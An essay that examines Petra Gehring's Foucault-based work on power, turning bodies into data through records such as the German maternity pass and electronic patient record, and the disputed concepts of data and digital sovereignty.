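# Petra Gehring on Power, Data and Algorithms: A Foucauldian Analysis

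## Foucault's account of power and Gehring's use of it

Petra Gehring (born 1961) is a German philosopher who works on technology and power and has advised German governments on data policy. Much of her work starts from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who studied how power works in prisons, schools and clinics. Gehring applies Foucault's question to data, asking what happens to people when institutions record, compare and sort them, and whether anyone rules by these means.

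Gehring has been professor of theoretical philosophy at the Technical University of Darmstadt since 2002. According to the university, they studied philosophy, political science and law, and their research covers biotechnologies, digital infrastructures and conceptual history, the study of how the meanings of terms change. Gehring's 2024 book, *Malleable Expertise*, is about how bioethics became established in Germany between science, politics and the public, according to the author page of its publisher, Suhrkamp.

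Gehring has been scientific director of the Hessian Centre for Responsible Digitality (ZEVEDI), a network of universities in the state of Hesse, since April 2020, and the centre's website lists them in that role. They have also chaired the Council for Information Infrastructures (RfII), an expert body that advises the federal and state governments on research data. RfII (2025) reported that the council confirmed Gehring as chair on 25 March 2025 for one more year. RfII (2022) had announced that the council's mandate would initially run until October 2026. Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, shows that the council was still active in May 2026 but does not list a chair, so Gehring's tenure is certain only up to spring 2026.

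Gehring writes about data infrastructure partly as an insider. The council proposed Germany's national research data infrastructure in 2016. In *NFDI*, Gehring (2022) looked back on how that came about, describing the perspective as somewhat subjective.

### Four concepts of power

Foucault set out his method for studying power, the analytics of power, in *The Will to Knowledge* (1976), the first volume of his history of sexuality. He argued that political theorists still modelled power on the king, as something that one person has, that others lack, and that takes the form of laws and prohibitions. In political thought, he wrote, we "still have not cut off the head of the king". He proposed to start with relations in which people act on one another, such as those between doctor and patient or teacher and pupil, and to examine the techniques by which one side shapes what the other does, before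 asking who holds the office and by what right.

Sovereign power, which Foucault associates with the king, is the power of a ruler or state to command, forbid and punish through law, and at the extreme to decide who shall die. Discipline, the subject of his *Discipline and Punish* (1975), trains individual bodies through timetables, partitioned rooms, observation, correction and examinations. Biopower manages and increases biological life. In 1976 Foucault gave it two poles, discipline of the individual body and regulation of the population, with its births, illnesses and deaths. Many later writers use "biopower" only for the regulation of populations, which hides how closely Foucault tied it to discipline.

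Foucault developed the concept of governmentality last, in his Paris lectures between 1977 and 1979. It covers ways of steering people's conduct indirectly, through knowledge, incentives and institutions. In the lecture of 1 February 1978 he tied it to the population as its target, to political economy as its main form of knowledge, and to "apparatuses of security", arrangements that keep risks such as food shortages or epidemics within tolerable limits.

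Vaccination shows the differences between these concepts well, and the example is partly Foucault's own. In January 1978 he compared three historical responses to disease. Medieval authorities drove lepers out by law and ritual. Magistrates in plague towns divided the streets into districts and had inspectors check every house. Eighteenth-century physicians worked out who caught smallpox, at what age and with what chance of dying, and they inoculated people to change those figures. Inoculation gave the patient a mild case to prevent a severe one. Foucault used this example to draw a distinction about norms. A drill sergeant starts with a norm and trains recruits towards it, whereas the physicians started with the measured distribution of cases and tried to bring the worst-hit groups, above all small children, closer to the rest.

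A present-day measles campaign involves all four forms of power. Since 2020, German law has required parents to prove that a child has had the vaccine before the child starts nursery, and the authorities can fine those who refuse, which is a plain case of sovereign power. A school doctor practises discipline by calling pupils in class by class, checking each vaccination booklet, noting any missing dose and sending for the child again. Biopower operates at the level of the population. The single child hardly matters to an epidemiologist, who looks at whether coverage reaches about 95 per cent and which districts or age groups fall short. A health insurer that sends reminders, opens a walk-in clinic near the shops and pays a small bonus is an example of governmentality, because it leaves the decision to the parents but changes the circumstances in which they make it. The same family can face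 the fine and be offered the bonus in the same week, and Foucault did not suppose that newer forms of power simply replace older ones.

### What "power without a sovereign" means

In this tradition power is a relation that people exercise through practices, so nobody can own it or hand it over whole. Foucault called power relations "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because every exercise of power has aims, which are usually easy to see where it takes place. For example, the doctor wants the booklets complete and the insurer wants lower costs. Power relations are also nonsubjective because the overall pattern, such as a society in which every child has a medical record from birth, need not follow from any one person's plan. Foucault warned readers against looking for a headquarters directing the pattern.

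Some people and organizations can still gain while others lose. The insurer may save money, and a family without the right papers may lose a nursery place. Foucault's concept of power includes this inequality, since the relations he had in mind are unequal as well as changeable. It also includes the state, which he treated as a result to explain. He thought the state forms when many such relations become fixed in institutions. People also resist, as when parents object or find a doctor who will sign a false certificate.

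The claim is about the order of explanation. Its drawback is that the more practices an analyst brings in, the harder it becomes to say who should answer for a harm. Other critics doubt the word "power" itself. Introducing a volume of essays on *Discipline and Punish*, Rölli and Nigro recall the sociologist Bruno Latour's complaint that theorists who talk of power claim to see forces hidden from the people concerned. Latour advised staying sober about power and using the word as little as possible. One might reply on Foucault's behalf that this objection is serious if "power" alone is offered as the explanation, but much weaker against an analysis that points to the booklet, the reminder and the threshold, all of which a parent can examine.

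### Gehring's reading of Foucault

Gehring wrote the opening chapter of Rölli and Nigro's volume, which grew out of a 2015 conference in Vienna. "Das invertierte Auge" ("The Inverted Eye") is about the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a tower. A guard in the tower can see every prisoner, but the prisoners can't tell whether the guard is there.

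Gehring observes that readers have twice made an icon of the Panopticon. In the 1970s, critics of schools, asylums and prisons took it for a machine that shapes people from within and makes them modern individuals. From the late 1990s, critics of digital technology recognised it in video cameras, traceable payments and the tracks users leave online. Gehring thinks both groups were too impressed by the gaze.

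The argument begins with the sovereign. Kings ruled by displaying their splendour and violence to their subjects. Discipline reversed this, making the subjects visible while their supervisors stayed out of view. Gehring adds that the techniques of power changed from symbolic to causal. Walls and sightlines affect a prisoner's behaviour whether or not they inspire awe.

The tower works even when it is empty, because a prisoner who can never establish that the watching has stopped must behave as if it continued. The prison can therefore do without the guard and, in the end, without anyone or anything watching. Foucault had written that the arrangement automates power and makes it impersonal, and for Gehring this automation is the real invention. Hierarchy remains, but only its effect still matters, not its source. Automation is also cheaper, because round-the-clock human observation takes a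 great deal of labour. Gehring complains that scholars still lack an economic definition of discipline, one that starts from gains in efficiency and leaves psychology aside.

That puts them at odds with a very common interpretation, on which the prisoner internalises the guard's gaze as a kind of conscience. Gehring first objects to the wording. Foucault wrote that the prisoner "inscribes" the power relation in himself (*inscrire en soi*), which the German translator, Walter Seitter, rendered as "internalises". On Gehring's account, the prisoner learns to manage the outside of the body: posture, gestures, facial expression. He becomes an actor, and acquires no more of an inner self than a driver who brakes for a speed camera. Other techniques produce inner selves. An examiner measures people, files the result and gives it back to them as a fact about who they are. In *The Will to Knowledge*,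 Foucault described how doctors and others drew confessions of desire out of people, which had a similar effect.

This philological argument is persuasive for the German debate. It explains less about surveillance studies in English, which Gehring also criticises, because the standard English translation already has "inscribes in himself" and many of its readers found internalisation there anyway. Their reading has some basis, since the same sentence ends with the prisoner becoming the principle of his own subjection, and Gehring concedes that the passage seems to suggest more than trained behaviour. The sharp distinction between outward training and the making of a self is therefore partly Gehring's own. It is still useful, because it lets us ask of any technique whether it changes what people do or determines what they are.

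Gehring concludes that panopticism cannot explain all present-day digital forms of rule, so an analyst has to reconstruct each arrangement separately and in its own period. The electronic ankle tag, for example, which Gehring examined in a 2013 essay, works without anyone needing to look at the wearer, who knows of a boundary that no one else in the street can see. Gehring compares its effect to an artificial disability, even an amputation. Gehring also counts intelligence tests, brain scans, opinion surveys and predictive genetic tests as techniques of examination, which experts use to bring out something hidden in a person so that it can be presented. Gehring doubts that "surveillance" is the right word for what Google, Facebook or the US National Security Agency do, and would rather speak of interlocking markets for communication and security, where data circulate as semi-finished goods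 and users' own hunger for data keeps demand up.

Gehring does not strictly follow the rule about separate reconstruction. They call the whole twentieth century "eyeless" and today's decentralised data collection epochal, though the rule should make one wary of such labels for an age.

The chapter also contains Gehring's nearest equivalent to the phrase "power without a sovereign". Gehring writes that people who look for the ruler see only emptiness, and to that extent are blind. The emptiness is the absence of an all-seeing ruler. There are still many interested parties, and Gehring says in the same chapter that those who track people down online include advertisers and packs of sexists.

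Gehring (2020) repeated this caution more combatively in *Foucault für alle Zwecke … hier* ("Foucault for all purposes … here"), a review of a collection of essays on Foucault and politics. She called Foucault a historian of knowledge and power and objected to contributors who looked to him for an ontology, a doctrine of what fundamentally exists. Kerstin Andermann had placed him near Spinoza, with power as a basic principle of being. Gehring argued that this required basic concepts that Foucault rejects. Mareike Gebhardt had recognised his plague and leprosy schemes in two EU regulations on refugees. Gehring found that this comparison went no further than noting resemblances, and asked whether visibility was really the key distinction for understanding the EU's system of border control.

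Karsten Schubert had argued that political theorists should locate freedom in institutions, and that doing so leads away from Foucault's method. In the review, Gehring agreed that Foucault has nothing to offer a concept of freedom based on institutions. This matters for data policy because, by Gehring's own account, anyone who wants to know which rights or agencies should protect people from those who hold their data will have to look beyond Foucault.

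TU Darmstadt lists "modal approaches to the problem of Power" among Gehring's current research topics. Modal concepts concern possibility and necessity. In the panopticon chapter, the possibility that somebody is looking constrains the prisoner, which may be why modal concepts suit the study of power. That connection is an inference, and Gehring does not present it as a theory in the chapter.

### The texts on data

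Gehring's monograph on Foucault, *Foucault. Die Philosophie im Archiv*, appeared in 2004, before the main writings on data, which begin with a 2005 essay on body data and the 2006 book *Was ist Biomacht?* ("What Is Biopower?"). The panopticon chapter and the 2013 essay on the ankle tag came next. An open-access volume from 2022 discusses data sovereignty, a disputed term for, roughly, a person's ability to shape how others use data about them. Gehring also speaks publicly about digital policy, including on the podcast *Digitalgespräch*, which they host with the physicist and philosopher Marlene Görger.

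Gehring does not appear to join these pieces into a theory of algorithmic power in any single work. Gehring wrote them over almost two decades and for different debates, so a reader who wants the general theory has to assemble it from them.

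## How bodies become data that can be compared and sorted

Gehring's essay on body data, *Biomacht Ökonomien* ("Biopower Economies"), appeared in 2005 in an issue on biotechnology of *polylog*, a journal of intercultural philosophy. It starts from the familiar complaint that medicine is commercialising the body, which Gehring considers true but incomplete. Blood, organs, cells and data all have buyers, and the inside of the body, which nobody exploited for millennia, has become a field for technical expansion.

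The first of Gehring's two theses is that bodies now circulate "not for money but like money", passing between individuals much as capital does. Her second is that the skin, which has marked where one person ends for longer than anyone can trace, is losing its force as a boundary because biology treats each of us as a mere instance of something larger, called "life".

### From blood to data

Physicians have cut into bodies since early modern anatomy, but Gehring thinks it comparatively new that they also connect one body with another. Gehring dates the first modern blood transfusion to 1908. Once doctors understood blood groups and could preserve blood safely, donation and storage became routine, and an industry grew around plasma and other components. Since then, blood has been traded as a commodity and has also passed from person to person as living matter.

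Organ transplantation required a new picture of the body. A recipient's defences attack a foreign kidney, so doctors have to keep suppressing them with drugs for the kidney to survive. Gehring argues that the concept of the immune system grew out of this experience and replaced the body's visible, tangible boundary with one that doctors can regulate. This can't be the concept's whole origin, since researchers had studied the body's defences against infection since the 1880s. Surgeons also needed donor bodies that counted as dead but contained living organs, and the concept of brain death provided them.

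From the 1980s, in vitro fertilisation allowed laboratories to store eggs, sperm and embryos and use them in various ways. Women bear the hormone treatment and the surgery, and Gehring calls them the shadow service providers of a reproduction industry. Embryonic stem cells, first cultivated from human embryos in 1998, come closest to the ideal behind these practices, a raw material that keeps dividing, might become any tissue and is no longer part of any particular person. Gehring adds that regrowing organs was still largely fantasy.

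Gehring distinguishes this body of substances from the data body (*Daten-Körper*), the body as it exists in recorded, comparable and transferable data. Gehring separates the two only to explain them. The distinction blurs in genetics, because DNA is a chemical that biologists read as a text. Gehring describes the universal data body as information turned into matter, with physical effects, and finds this paradoxical.

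### The maternity record

Gehring writes that medical data are explosive because people take them as unalterable facts of nature, although they are always social facts too. In the twentieth century, health authorities began to collect sets of such data from entire populations. They kept the data available in a standard form on passes and chip cards that people carry on their bodies.

In West Germany, pregnancy care became a model for turning bodies into data. Since the 1960s at the latest, every pregnant woman has received a *Mutterpass*, a booklet she is supposed to keep with her. According to Gehring, it contains detailed measurements, a log of the pregnancy, and psychological and social information. A doctor enters the woman's blood group, antibodies, weight and blood pressure, and compares the ultrasound measurements with printed growth curves. The booklet also has a numbered list of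 risks, including being under 18 or over 35 and particular psychological or social strain. A healthy woman of 36 can therefore be classified as a "risk pregnancy" because of her age alone.

Gehring is most interested in why women comply. They face a growing series of appointments, measurements and scans. Those who stay away are held to a morality of prevention, according to which a good mother leaves nothing to chance. If that fails to persuade them, they are threatened with having to bear the financial risk themselves. The state therefore doesn't need to compel them with a law that might look like a violation of basic rights.

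German law supports Gehring on this last point, since it entitles insured women to the check-ups without obliging them to attend. The threat about costs is the weakest part of the account. Gehring cites no rule or case, and the statutory insurers pay for a birth whether or not the mother went to her appointments. Moral pressure and the convenience of a free service that everybody else uses probably explain more about why women attend.

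The newborn's data also go into the booklet and from there, Gehring says, into several national registers. Gehring admits to not knowing whether the mothers' data are also collected centrally. This matters because central data could be searched for everyone with a certain antibody, which nobody can do with a million paper booklets that women carry themselves and can leave at home.

Gehring calls the Nazi hereditary health pass the inglorious prototype of all such documents. It recorded a person's supposed hereditary traits, and the authorities could use these entries to exclude some people from having children and to encourage others. The comparison with the *Mutterpass* is fair in terms of format, since both documents attach a standard set of data to a person and are used to measure that person against a norm. But it is misleading if it ignores the possible consequences of an entry in the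 Nazi pass. The Nazi state had a sterilisation law and special courts, and its doctors sterilised about 400,000 people.

### What a single value means

A pass holds separate pieces of knowledge. Gehring thinks genome research goes further, because it treats a person's entire genetic make-up as one huge data set within a still larger one belonging to the species. A single value always counts in relation to a whole population, and it either lies within the normal distribution or deviates from it.

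In an invented example, a laboratory measures a protein in the blood of 10,000 pregnant women and classes the highest 5 per cent, the 500 women with readings above 42, as conspicuous. A woman with a reading of 40 goes home reassured. The laboratory then switches to a reference group of younger women, whose readings are generally lower, so the top 5 per cent now begins at 38. The same woman is now conspicuous and has to come back for a scan, though nothing in her body has changed.

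Suppose also that 20 of the original 10,000 women carry a child with the disease in question, and that 18 of these are among the 500. The risk is then 18 in 500, or 3.6 per cent, among women with a conspicuous result, and about 0.02 per cent among the rest. Both percentages describe groups of women rather than any one woman's blood. The laboratory was right to look more closely, but 482 of the 500 women were alarmed although their child did not have the disease.

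Gehring sees this logic at its purest in genetic screening, the testing of a whole population, where they argue that each piece of information has its maximum value because all the cases are known. This is only half right, because a good sample of a few thousand people shows what is normal nearly as well as a complete count. Complete coverage matters instead because it lets the authorities find every individual who deviates.

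Computer-aided biometrics extends the comparison to the outside of the body. Software divides a hand or a face into measurable points and checks them for correlations with genetic data. Gehring imagines links between a crease of the thumb and a hereditary disease, or between the position of the eyes and alcoholism. Doctors now use programs that suggest rare genetic syndromes from a photograph of a face, so it was reasonable to guess that visible features could be linked to hereditary disease. The link to alcoholism is much more doubtful and recalls old attempts to read character from faces.

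Gehring's examples of total collection are projects in Iceland, Estonia and Cyprus that were gathering medical and biographical data of every kind, without having to say in advance what the data were for, because any of it might turn out to be genetically relevant. Gehring concludes that collecting becomes an end in itself and that the stock of data becomes capital from which someone may one day develop a product.

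The word "total" only partly fits the history of these projects. Estonia recruited volunteers who gave their consent. In 1998 Iceland's parliament authorized a central database of health records that would include everyone who did not object, and the government licensed the company deCODE to run it. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that a woman could keep her dead father's records out because information about her could be inferred from them, and the database was never built. The ruling shows that a court could stop such a project. It also supports Gehring's thesis about the skin, since the judges accepted that data from one body were partly about another.

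### The surplus value of life

Gehring's book *Was ist Biomacht?* followed in 2006, with the subtitle *Vom zweifelhaften Mehrwert des Lebens* ("On the dubious surplus value of life"). *Mehrwert* is Marx's term for the value workers produce beyond their wages. In everyday German it also means any added benefit.

In the 2005 essay, Gehring writes that profit is the surplus of a merely commercial economy. In the bio-economy, money is a means and life itself is supposed to grow, with people living longer, better and more productively. Gehring suspects that the general gain on offer is lifetime, which people can buy once substances and data can be stored and transferred. The hope of a body that does not die may lie behind this.

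This only makes sense if life can be added up across persons. In *Sex, Generativität, Leben*, a paper from a 2006 sociology congress, Gehring (2008) explains where that idea came from. In the nineteenth century, "life" came to mean a quasi-material continuum that flows through individuals and belongs to the whole population. People look after it for a while and pass it on. Each couple's choices became a matter for the species, and reformers with very different moral views could agree that individuals owed the species healthy children. Gehring calls this idea of life a highly modern myth that operates in sociology and social policy as much as in biology.

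The surplus may be dubious because a population can gain years of life on average while a particular woman has more medical appointments and no benefit from them.

### How far the comparison with money holds

Gehring wavers on whether circulation is a metaphor. At the start of the essay, Gehring says that the idea of the body as "life" really, not metaphorically, undermines the unity of the individual. Near the end, Gehring calls circulation a "metaphor" chosen for description, and says that the boundary of the skin is loosening, not dissolving.

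The comparison with money fits badly if taken literally. Any ten-euro note can replace any other and keeps changing hands, whereas a kidney needs a matching recipient and stays with that person. Blood is a little closer to money, because a clinic can swap one bag for another of the same group, but the patient uses it up. Data do not change hands as money does, since a clinic that sends a result to a laboratory still has it. Data do resemble money as a common measure, because percentiles make one pregnancy comparable with another, much as prices make a loaf of bread comparable with a haircut. I would keep the comparison only for measurement, which is all that the analysis of the *Mutterpass* needs.

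Gehring may underrate profit. Her essay mentions the blood market, the illegal trade and the boom in fertility clinics, but it treats money as secondary. *Biokapital* (Barla, Kluzik and Lemke, 2022) combines Foucault with Marx and examines who does the work, who takes the risks and who earns. It reports the anthropologist Kaushik Sunder Rajan's research on drug trials in India, where mostly poor or unemployed people offered their bodies for testing and seldom received the resulting treatments. Calling "life" the real gain hides the fact that some people's lives are put at risk to improve the lives of others.

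Birch and Tyfield (2015), in *Biowert, Biokapital*, take up the theory of the bio-economy from the economic side. In an English-language article, they criticise the "fetishization" of everything "bio" and point instead to ordinary economic and financial processes. Susanne Lettow likewise argues that historically specific practices and relations are at stake, not "life itself". She draws on Marx's analysis of ground rent, the income a landowner receives for access to land. On that view, a company with exclusive access to a nation's health records would earn money because it can keep others out, and we could explain its income without assuming that life has any special productivity.

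This objection seems right to me about where the money comes from, but Gehring could reply that it doesn't explain the demand. Investors pay for access to health data because patients and governments want longer lives, and the history of the concept of life helps explain why they want them in this form.

Gehring's essay also has very little about medical benefit. The *Mutterpass*, for example, records a woman's blood group. If she is Rhesus-negative and her child is Rhesus-positive, her body may form antibodies that endanger her next child. Doctors prevent this with an injection made from donors' plasma. This is a clear case of what Gehring describes, with data and substances used together across several bodies, and it saves children's lives. An analysis of power should include this benefit, because it is a large part of why women keep their appointments.

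The sociologist Thomas Lemke offers a useful contrast to Gehring on consent. In *Biopolitics and beyond* (2014), he agrees with much of her diagnosis, including that Foucault assumed a body with fixed borders and that cells and organs can now outlive the person they came from. But he warns against studying technologies in isolation from political strategies. He wants to study biopolitics together with governmentality, including how people guide themselves. Applied to pregnancy, this would mean asking how a woman comes to regard the check-ups as her own responsible decision. Gehring calls the mechanism a "morality of prevention" but doesn't show how it operates, and she says little about what the women in her essay want.

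The British sociologist Nikolas Rose puts more weight on the individual than Gehring does. In Barla and colleagues' summary of his "politics of life itself", nineteenth-century biopolitics fought disease and prepared bodies for school, barracks and factory, while today's biopolitics aims to control and optimise vital capacities, down to cells and genes. Rose also describes patients who act for themselves, for example by organising around a shared diagnosis and pressing for research. Gehring's account of streams of anonymous life leaves little room for such patients.

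Gehring could best reply that the comparison is set up before any individual chooses. A woman may refuse a test, or demand one, but she does not choose the reference group that decides whether her reading of 40 is normal. Even the most personal risk profile describes her place in a population. Lemke concedes this when he writes that genetic profiles locate individuals within a collective gene pool. Gehring therefore explains the system of comparison better than Lemke and Rose do, although they explain better why people take part in it.

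Another reason not to let consent settle the matter is that people give or refuse it for procedures that others have already made normal. Strotmann (2025), in *Bioethik als flexible Machtform*, a review of Gehring's history of German bioethics, describes bioethics as a flexible form of power. Its advice is not legally binding, but it has helped to shift norms, gradually softening the borders between laboratory, therapy and everyday life.

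### The electronic patient record

Germany has since introduced a far larger data body than the *Mutterpass*. In January 2025 the statutory health insurers began setting up an electronic patient record for everyone they cover who had not objected. It holds doctors' letters, findings and a list of medicines compiled automatically from electronic prescriptions. The law also provides for an electronic *Mutterpass* in the record. Gehring's essay is twenty years older, so what follows extends its claims and is not Gehring's own verdict.

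The claim that a whole population can be recorded without forcing anyone holds up well, though the mechanism is different. Most people have a record because they did nothing. Neither the morality of prevention nor a threat about costs was needed, and the law forbids disadvantaging patients who refuse access. But the state did require insurers to create the records and doctors to fill them. Legal compulsion has moved from patients to institutions, which one would not expect from Gehring's account of the *Mutterpass*.

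So far, the patient record allows less comparison than it seems to. Many of its documents are files for a doctor to read, much like the separate pieces of knowledge that Gehring found in passes. A computer can, however, compare the list of medicines across millions of people. A separate 2024 rule comes closer to the sorting Gehring described. It allows insurers to search their own billing data, but not the patient record, for signs that a member may be at risk of cancer, for example, and to warn that person. Members can object to this too.

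Calling the collection an end in itself is too strong, provided that someone enforces the law's limits on how the data can be used. The law provides for pseudonymised data from the records to go to a national research data centre, where companies as well as universities can apply to use them. Many of the uses are unknown when the data are collected, as in Gehring's account of the genome projects. But the law lists the permitted purposes and forbids others, such as advertising or decisions about someone's insurance contract, and patients can refuse to let their data go to research.

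The thesis about the skin holds up best when applied to the right to object. This right belongs to one person and covers that person's file. A patient can easily use it to lock the record from an inquisitive dentist. But it does not cover the reference values and risk groups that researchers calculate from everyone else's data, and a doctor will still apply these to the patient who objected.

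## Who can be sovereign over data?

The right to object to a patient record draws on an idea that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out in 1983. Parliament had ordered a full census that many people planned to boycott, and the judges struck down parts of the census law. They wrote that no data is "trivial" once it can be processed automatically. An address or a year of birth reveals little by itself, but nobody can predict what it will reveal once a computer can link it with other records.

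The judges therefore recognised a right to informational self-determination, under which people may, in principle, decide whether to disclose their personal data and how others may use them. The German constitution of 1949 had no article on data, so the judges derived the right from human dignity and the free development of personality. They argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them will hesitate to use their freedoms, which harms democracy. The right holds only "in principle" because laws can restrict it, and the government held a revised census in 1987.

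Augsberg and Gehring (2022) begin *Datensouveränität* ("Data Sovereignty") with this judgment. Steffen Augsberg is a professor of public law in Giessen. The essay collection came out of a project group at Gehring's centre, and ZEVEDI's *Data Sovereignty*, a web page about the group, lists Augsberg as spokesperson and Gehring as deputy. They wrote the introduction together, and Gehring alone wrote one chapter, which does not quite agree with the introduction.

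One contributor, Kevin Ferber, discusses a weakness in the court's wording, which makes personal data sound like property. He cites the jurist Gabriele Britz, who argued that the harm lies in the disadvantageous decisions people expect others to make based on the data. On this view, control over data is only one way to prevent that harm. This fits Gehring's work on body data well, since a pregnant woman who owned her blood test results still could not change the threshold that puts her in a risk group.

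### Two terms and their histories

In her solo chapter, Gehring complains that politicians and scholars constantly confuse "data sovereignty" with "digital sovereignty", and she traces both terms through German policy papers from 2013 onwards.

Data sovereignty is about individuals and their personal data. In 2014 a lawyer named Seidel, who managed projects at the Fraunhofer research organisation, called for a basic right to it. He wanted citizens to have a property-like economic right in their data, so that they could direct its use instead of only consenting or refusing. According to Seidel, data protection advocates had introduced the term "data sovereignty" in the 2000s, when they wanted patients to be able to delete data under the planned electronic health card.

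The economics ministry took up the term "data sovereignty" in 2016 and declared that avoiding data collection could no longer be the guiding principle. Gehring notes that data security and data sovereignty have replaced data protection in the key passage, which leaves citizens to protect themselves. In 2017 the German Ethics Council proposed a milder version, which it called "responsible informational shaping of freedom". The council said individuals should be able to decide what they share and with whom, and society should be able to benefit from data as a common resource.

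The term "digital sovereignty" also applied to individuals at first, but it described a skill. In 2013 a council that coordinates public IT in Germany used it to mean competence with digital media, and found the population lagging. The meaning changed in 2019, when the federal government's Data Ethics Commission wrote of the "digital sovereignty of Germany and Europe". The commission feared that competitors could learn how German firms work internally from data flowing abroad. A year later Chancellor Angela Merkel told the European Parliament that Europe must become digitally sovereign, and the term now mostly means independence from foreign providers.

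| | Data sovereignty | Digital sovereignty as a skill (2013) | Digital sovereignty of states (from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is sovereign? | The individual as citizen and consumer | The individual user | Germany or the European Union |
| Over what? | Personal data | Their own use of digital media | The technology and services they depend on |
| By what means? | Consent, conditions on use, donation or sale | Education | Legislation, European infrastructure, key technologies |

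Suppose a German hospital moves its patient files from an American cloud provider to a German one. Germany becomes a little more independent, but the patients gain no say over who reads their files. An American provider that offered patients detailed controls would give them that say without making Germany more independent.

The federal government ignores the distinction in its 2021 data strategy. Gehring counts 33 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the document and finds that it uses *data* sovereignty to mean independence from cloud companies. The glossary defines both terms, but so circularly that one could swap the definitions.

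### Sovereignty without full control

In the introduction, Augsberg and Gehring allow sovereignty a wider range of meanings, between an absolute and a relative pole. The absolute pole is the independent ruler or state, and here they quote the jurist Carl Schmitt's much-used definition of the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of exception. The relative pole comes from everyday German, in which someone who copes well with a difficult situation handles it *souverän*. Popular sovereignty lies somewhere between the two, because citizens authorise the law and also live under it.

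For data, they choose the relative sense of sovereignty. They write that permanent full control is illusory and that demanding it would overstretch the idea of self-determination. In their view, it is enough that people are not helplessly subject to a technology and keep some influence over what happens to them. People can even be fully sovereign when they knowingly give up control, as when a patient releases her records for cancer research.

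Even a cookie banner gives its reader some influence, and Augsberg and Gehring deliberately leave open how much is enough. But they say the law must at least prevent any access to data that takes away people's control over the conditions of their own actions. This test is useful, although a court would still have to decide whether a personalised price or a news feed fails it.

They see the vagueness of "sovereignty" as an opportunity, because people who argue about a new concept are negotiating part of the future. Unlike "ownership", the term has no fixed legal consequences, so legislators can adapt it to medicine, cars or banking.

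The lawyer Oliver Vettermann calls data sovereignty an empty formula. In *Die Infrastruktur, mein digitaler Zwilling und ich*, Vettermann (2023) sorts the term's uses under five headings, from economic competitiveness to a person's control over their own data. Packard, in *Streit um digitale Souveränität*, also finds deep disagreement about the meaning and purpose of digital sovereignty, but thinks the underlying question is clearly how individuals and groups can preserve and shape their freedom.

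Gehring (2024) sharply criticised vague uses of "sovereignty" in a review of *Was heißt digitale Souveränität?* by Glasze, Odzuck and Staples (2022), another collection of essays. Its editors also defended the term's many meanings, and its introduction called sovereignty a "productive myth". Gehring suspected the editors of giving themselves permission to use the term for anything they liked, and asked where scholarship ends and merely wanting to join in begins.

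This is hard to reconcile with "ambiguity as opportunity", a phrase Gehring had co-signed two years earlier. Much of the review complains that authors mix up two terms or never test them against actual policies, and Gehring could make that complaint while still accepting a term with open edges. But Gehring also faults the editors for recommending the term precisely because it points in several directions at once, which is close to what the 2022 introduction does. The better guide to Gehring's considered view is their own chapter, where they insist on keeping the terms apart.

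### Foucault on the sovereign who remains

In the introduction, Augsberg and Gehring quote Foucault's remark that "the problem of sovereignty is not eliminated" and has become more acute than ever. They think something similar is true of the digital sphere. In the 1978 lecture on governmentality, where the remark appears, Foucault argued that the new way of governing left political thinkers such as Rousseau with a harder question than before, because they had to work out what legal and institutional form sovereignty could still take.

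Foucault's remark suggests that infrastructure has not replaced sovereign actors, even when scoring programs, standards and databases steer people without anyone giving orders. Gehring's essay on the panopticon, with its empty tower, could give the opposite impression. But the more an institution governs through data, the more urgently people need to know who authorised it, who can stop it and who answers for the harm.

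The economists Wolfgang Kerber and Karsten Zolna discuss a case in the volume that shows what the simple view would miss. Facebook required its users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and from many outside websites. In 2019 the German competition authority prohibited this as an abuse of market dominance, the first decision of its kind in the world, and ordered Facebook to let people use the network without agreeing to the combination. In 2023 the European Court of Justice confirmed that a competition authority may take breaches of data protection law into account. An account of the data flows alone would explain how Facebook built its user profiles, but would leave out the company's role in setting the terms and the authority's role in forbidding them.

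The introduction asserts the parallel with Foucault without arguing for it. Foucault was thinking of the state, whereas the book is mostly about the individual. Augsberg quotes the same line in his own chapter and then turns to people's sovereignty over their bodies, for example in decisions about ending their lives. He writes that bodies make us dependent on others and that we are simply not "masters of ourselves". This supports the relative sense of sovereignty, but it has little to do with Foucault's question about the legal form of the state.

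Gehring is more concrete about the state, arguing that fully automated law would conflict with popular sovereignty even if the program made no mistakes. In a democracy, law carries out a political will that citizens have formed freely, so applying it must remain something they can recognise as an action. Judges also have to weigh the individual case. A Foucauldian analysis of power does not by itself supply this reason for keeping a responsible actor in place.

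### From defence to action

Augsberg and Gehring use this wider view of power to argue that citizens need more than protection. Their argument has four premises:

1. Freedom includes leading one's life by one's own decisions.
2. Whoever can collect, combine and analyse extensive personal data can steer or "nudge" people into decisions they would not otherwise have made.
3. Power over data can therefore restrict freedom by subtly changing people's preferences or surroundings, as well as by forcing them to disclose something.
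4. Rights of defence keep others away from the data, and consent allows only a yes or a no. Neither lets people say how others may use what they share.

They conclude that citizens also need ways to attach conditions to the use of their data, enforce their rights online and manage data jointly with others, for example in cooperatives. Augsberg made the same case as a guest on Gehring's podcast. ZEVEDI's *From data protection to data sovereignty* (2022) summarises the argument that people who can only "protect" or "give away" their data cannot use it for purposes they choose.

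Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let an app record how hard they brake. A right of defence lets a driver refuse and pay the full price. A right to act would let her allow the insurer to use the data for her premium but not for advertising, and have them deleted after a year. This is an improvement, but if most careful drivers accept the offer, the insurer may conclude that those who refuse are a bad risk and charge them more, and no driver can prevent this by attaching conditions to her own data.

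Kerber and Zolna describe the general problem as an external effect. A company can analyse data from some members of a group and draw conclusions about others who never consented. The case for collective action is therefore much stronger than the case for individual choice. A drivers' association could bargain over the scoring rule, and parliament could ban the surcharge.

The second premise also creates a problem for the conclusion. If companies can shape what people want, they can also shape the wish to share data. Augsberg and Gehring partly address this by calling for instruments that limit manipulation, but such limits are themselves a form of protection. Their argument shows that rights of defence are insufficient but gives no reason to weaken them.

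### The dispute over data protection

Germany's data protection authorities feared such a weakening. In 2017 their joint conference called data sovereignty a political slogan that promised people absolute control over their data, though existing law grants such control at most in the innermost area of private life. They said the real aim was to turn data into a purely economic good and to disguise cuts in protection. They wanted to keep the principle that nobody may process personal data without a legal ground. In a second statement they said data sovereignty might supplement informational self-determination but must never replace it.

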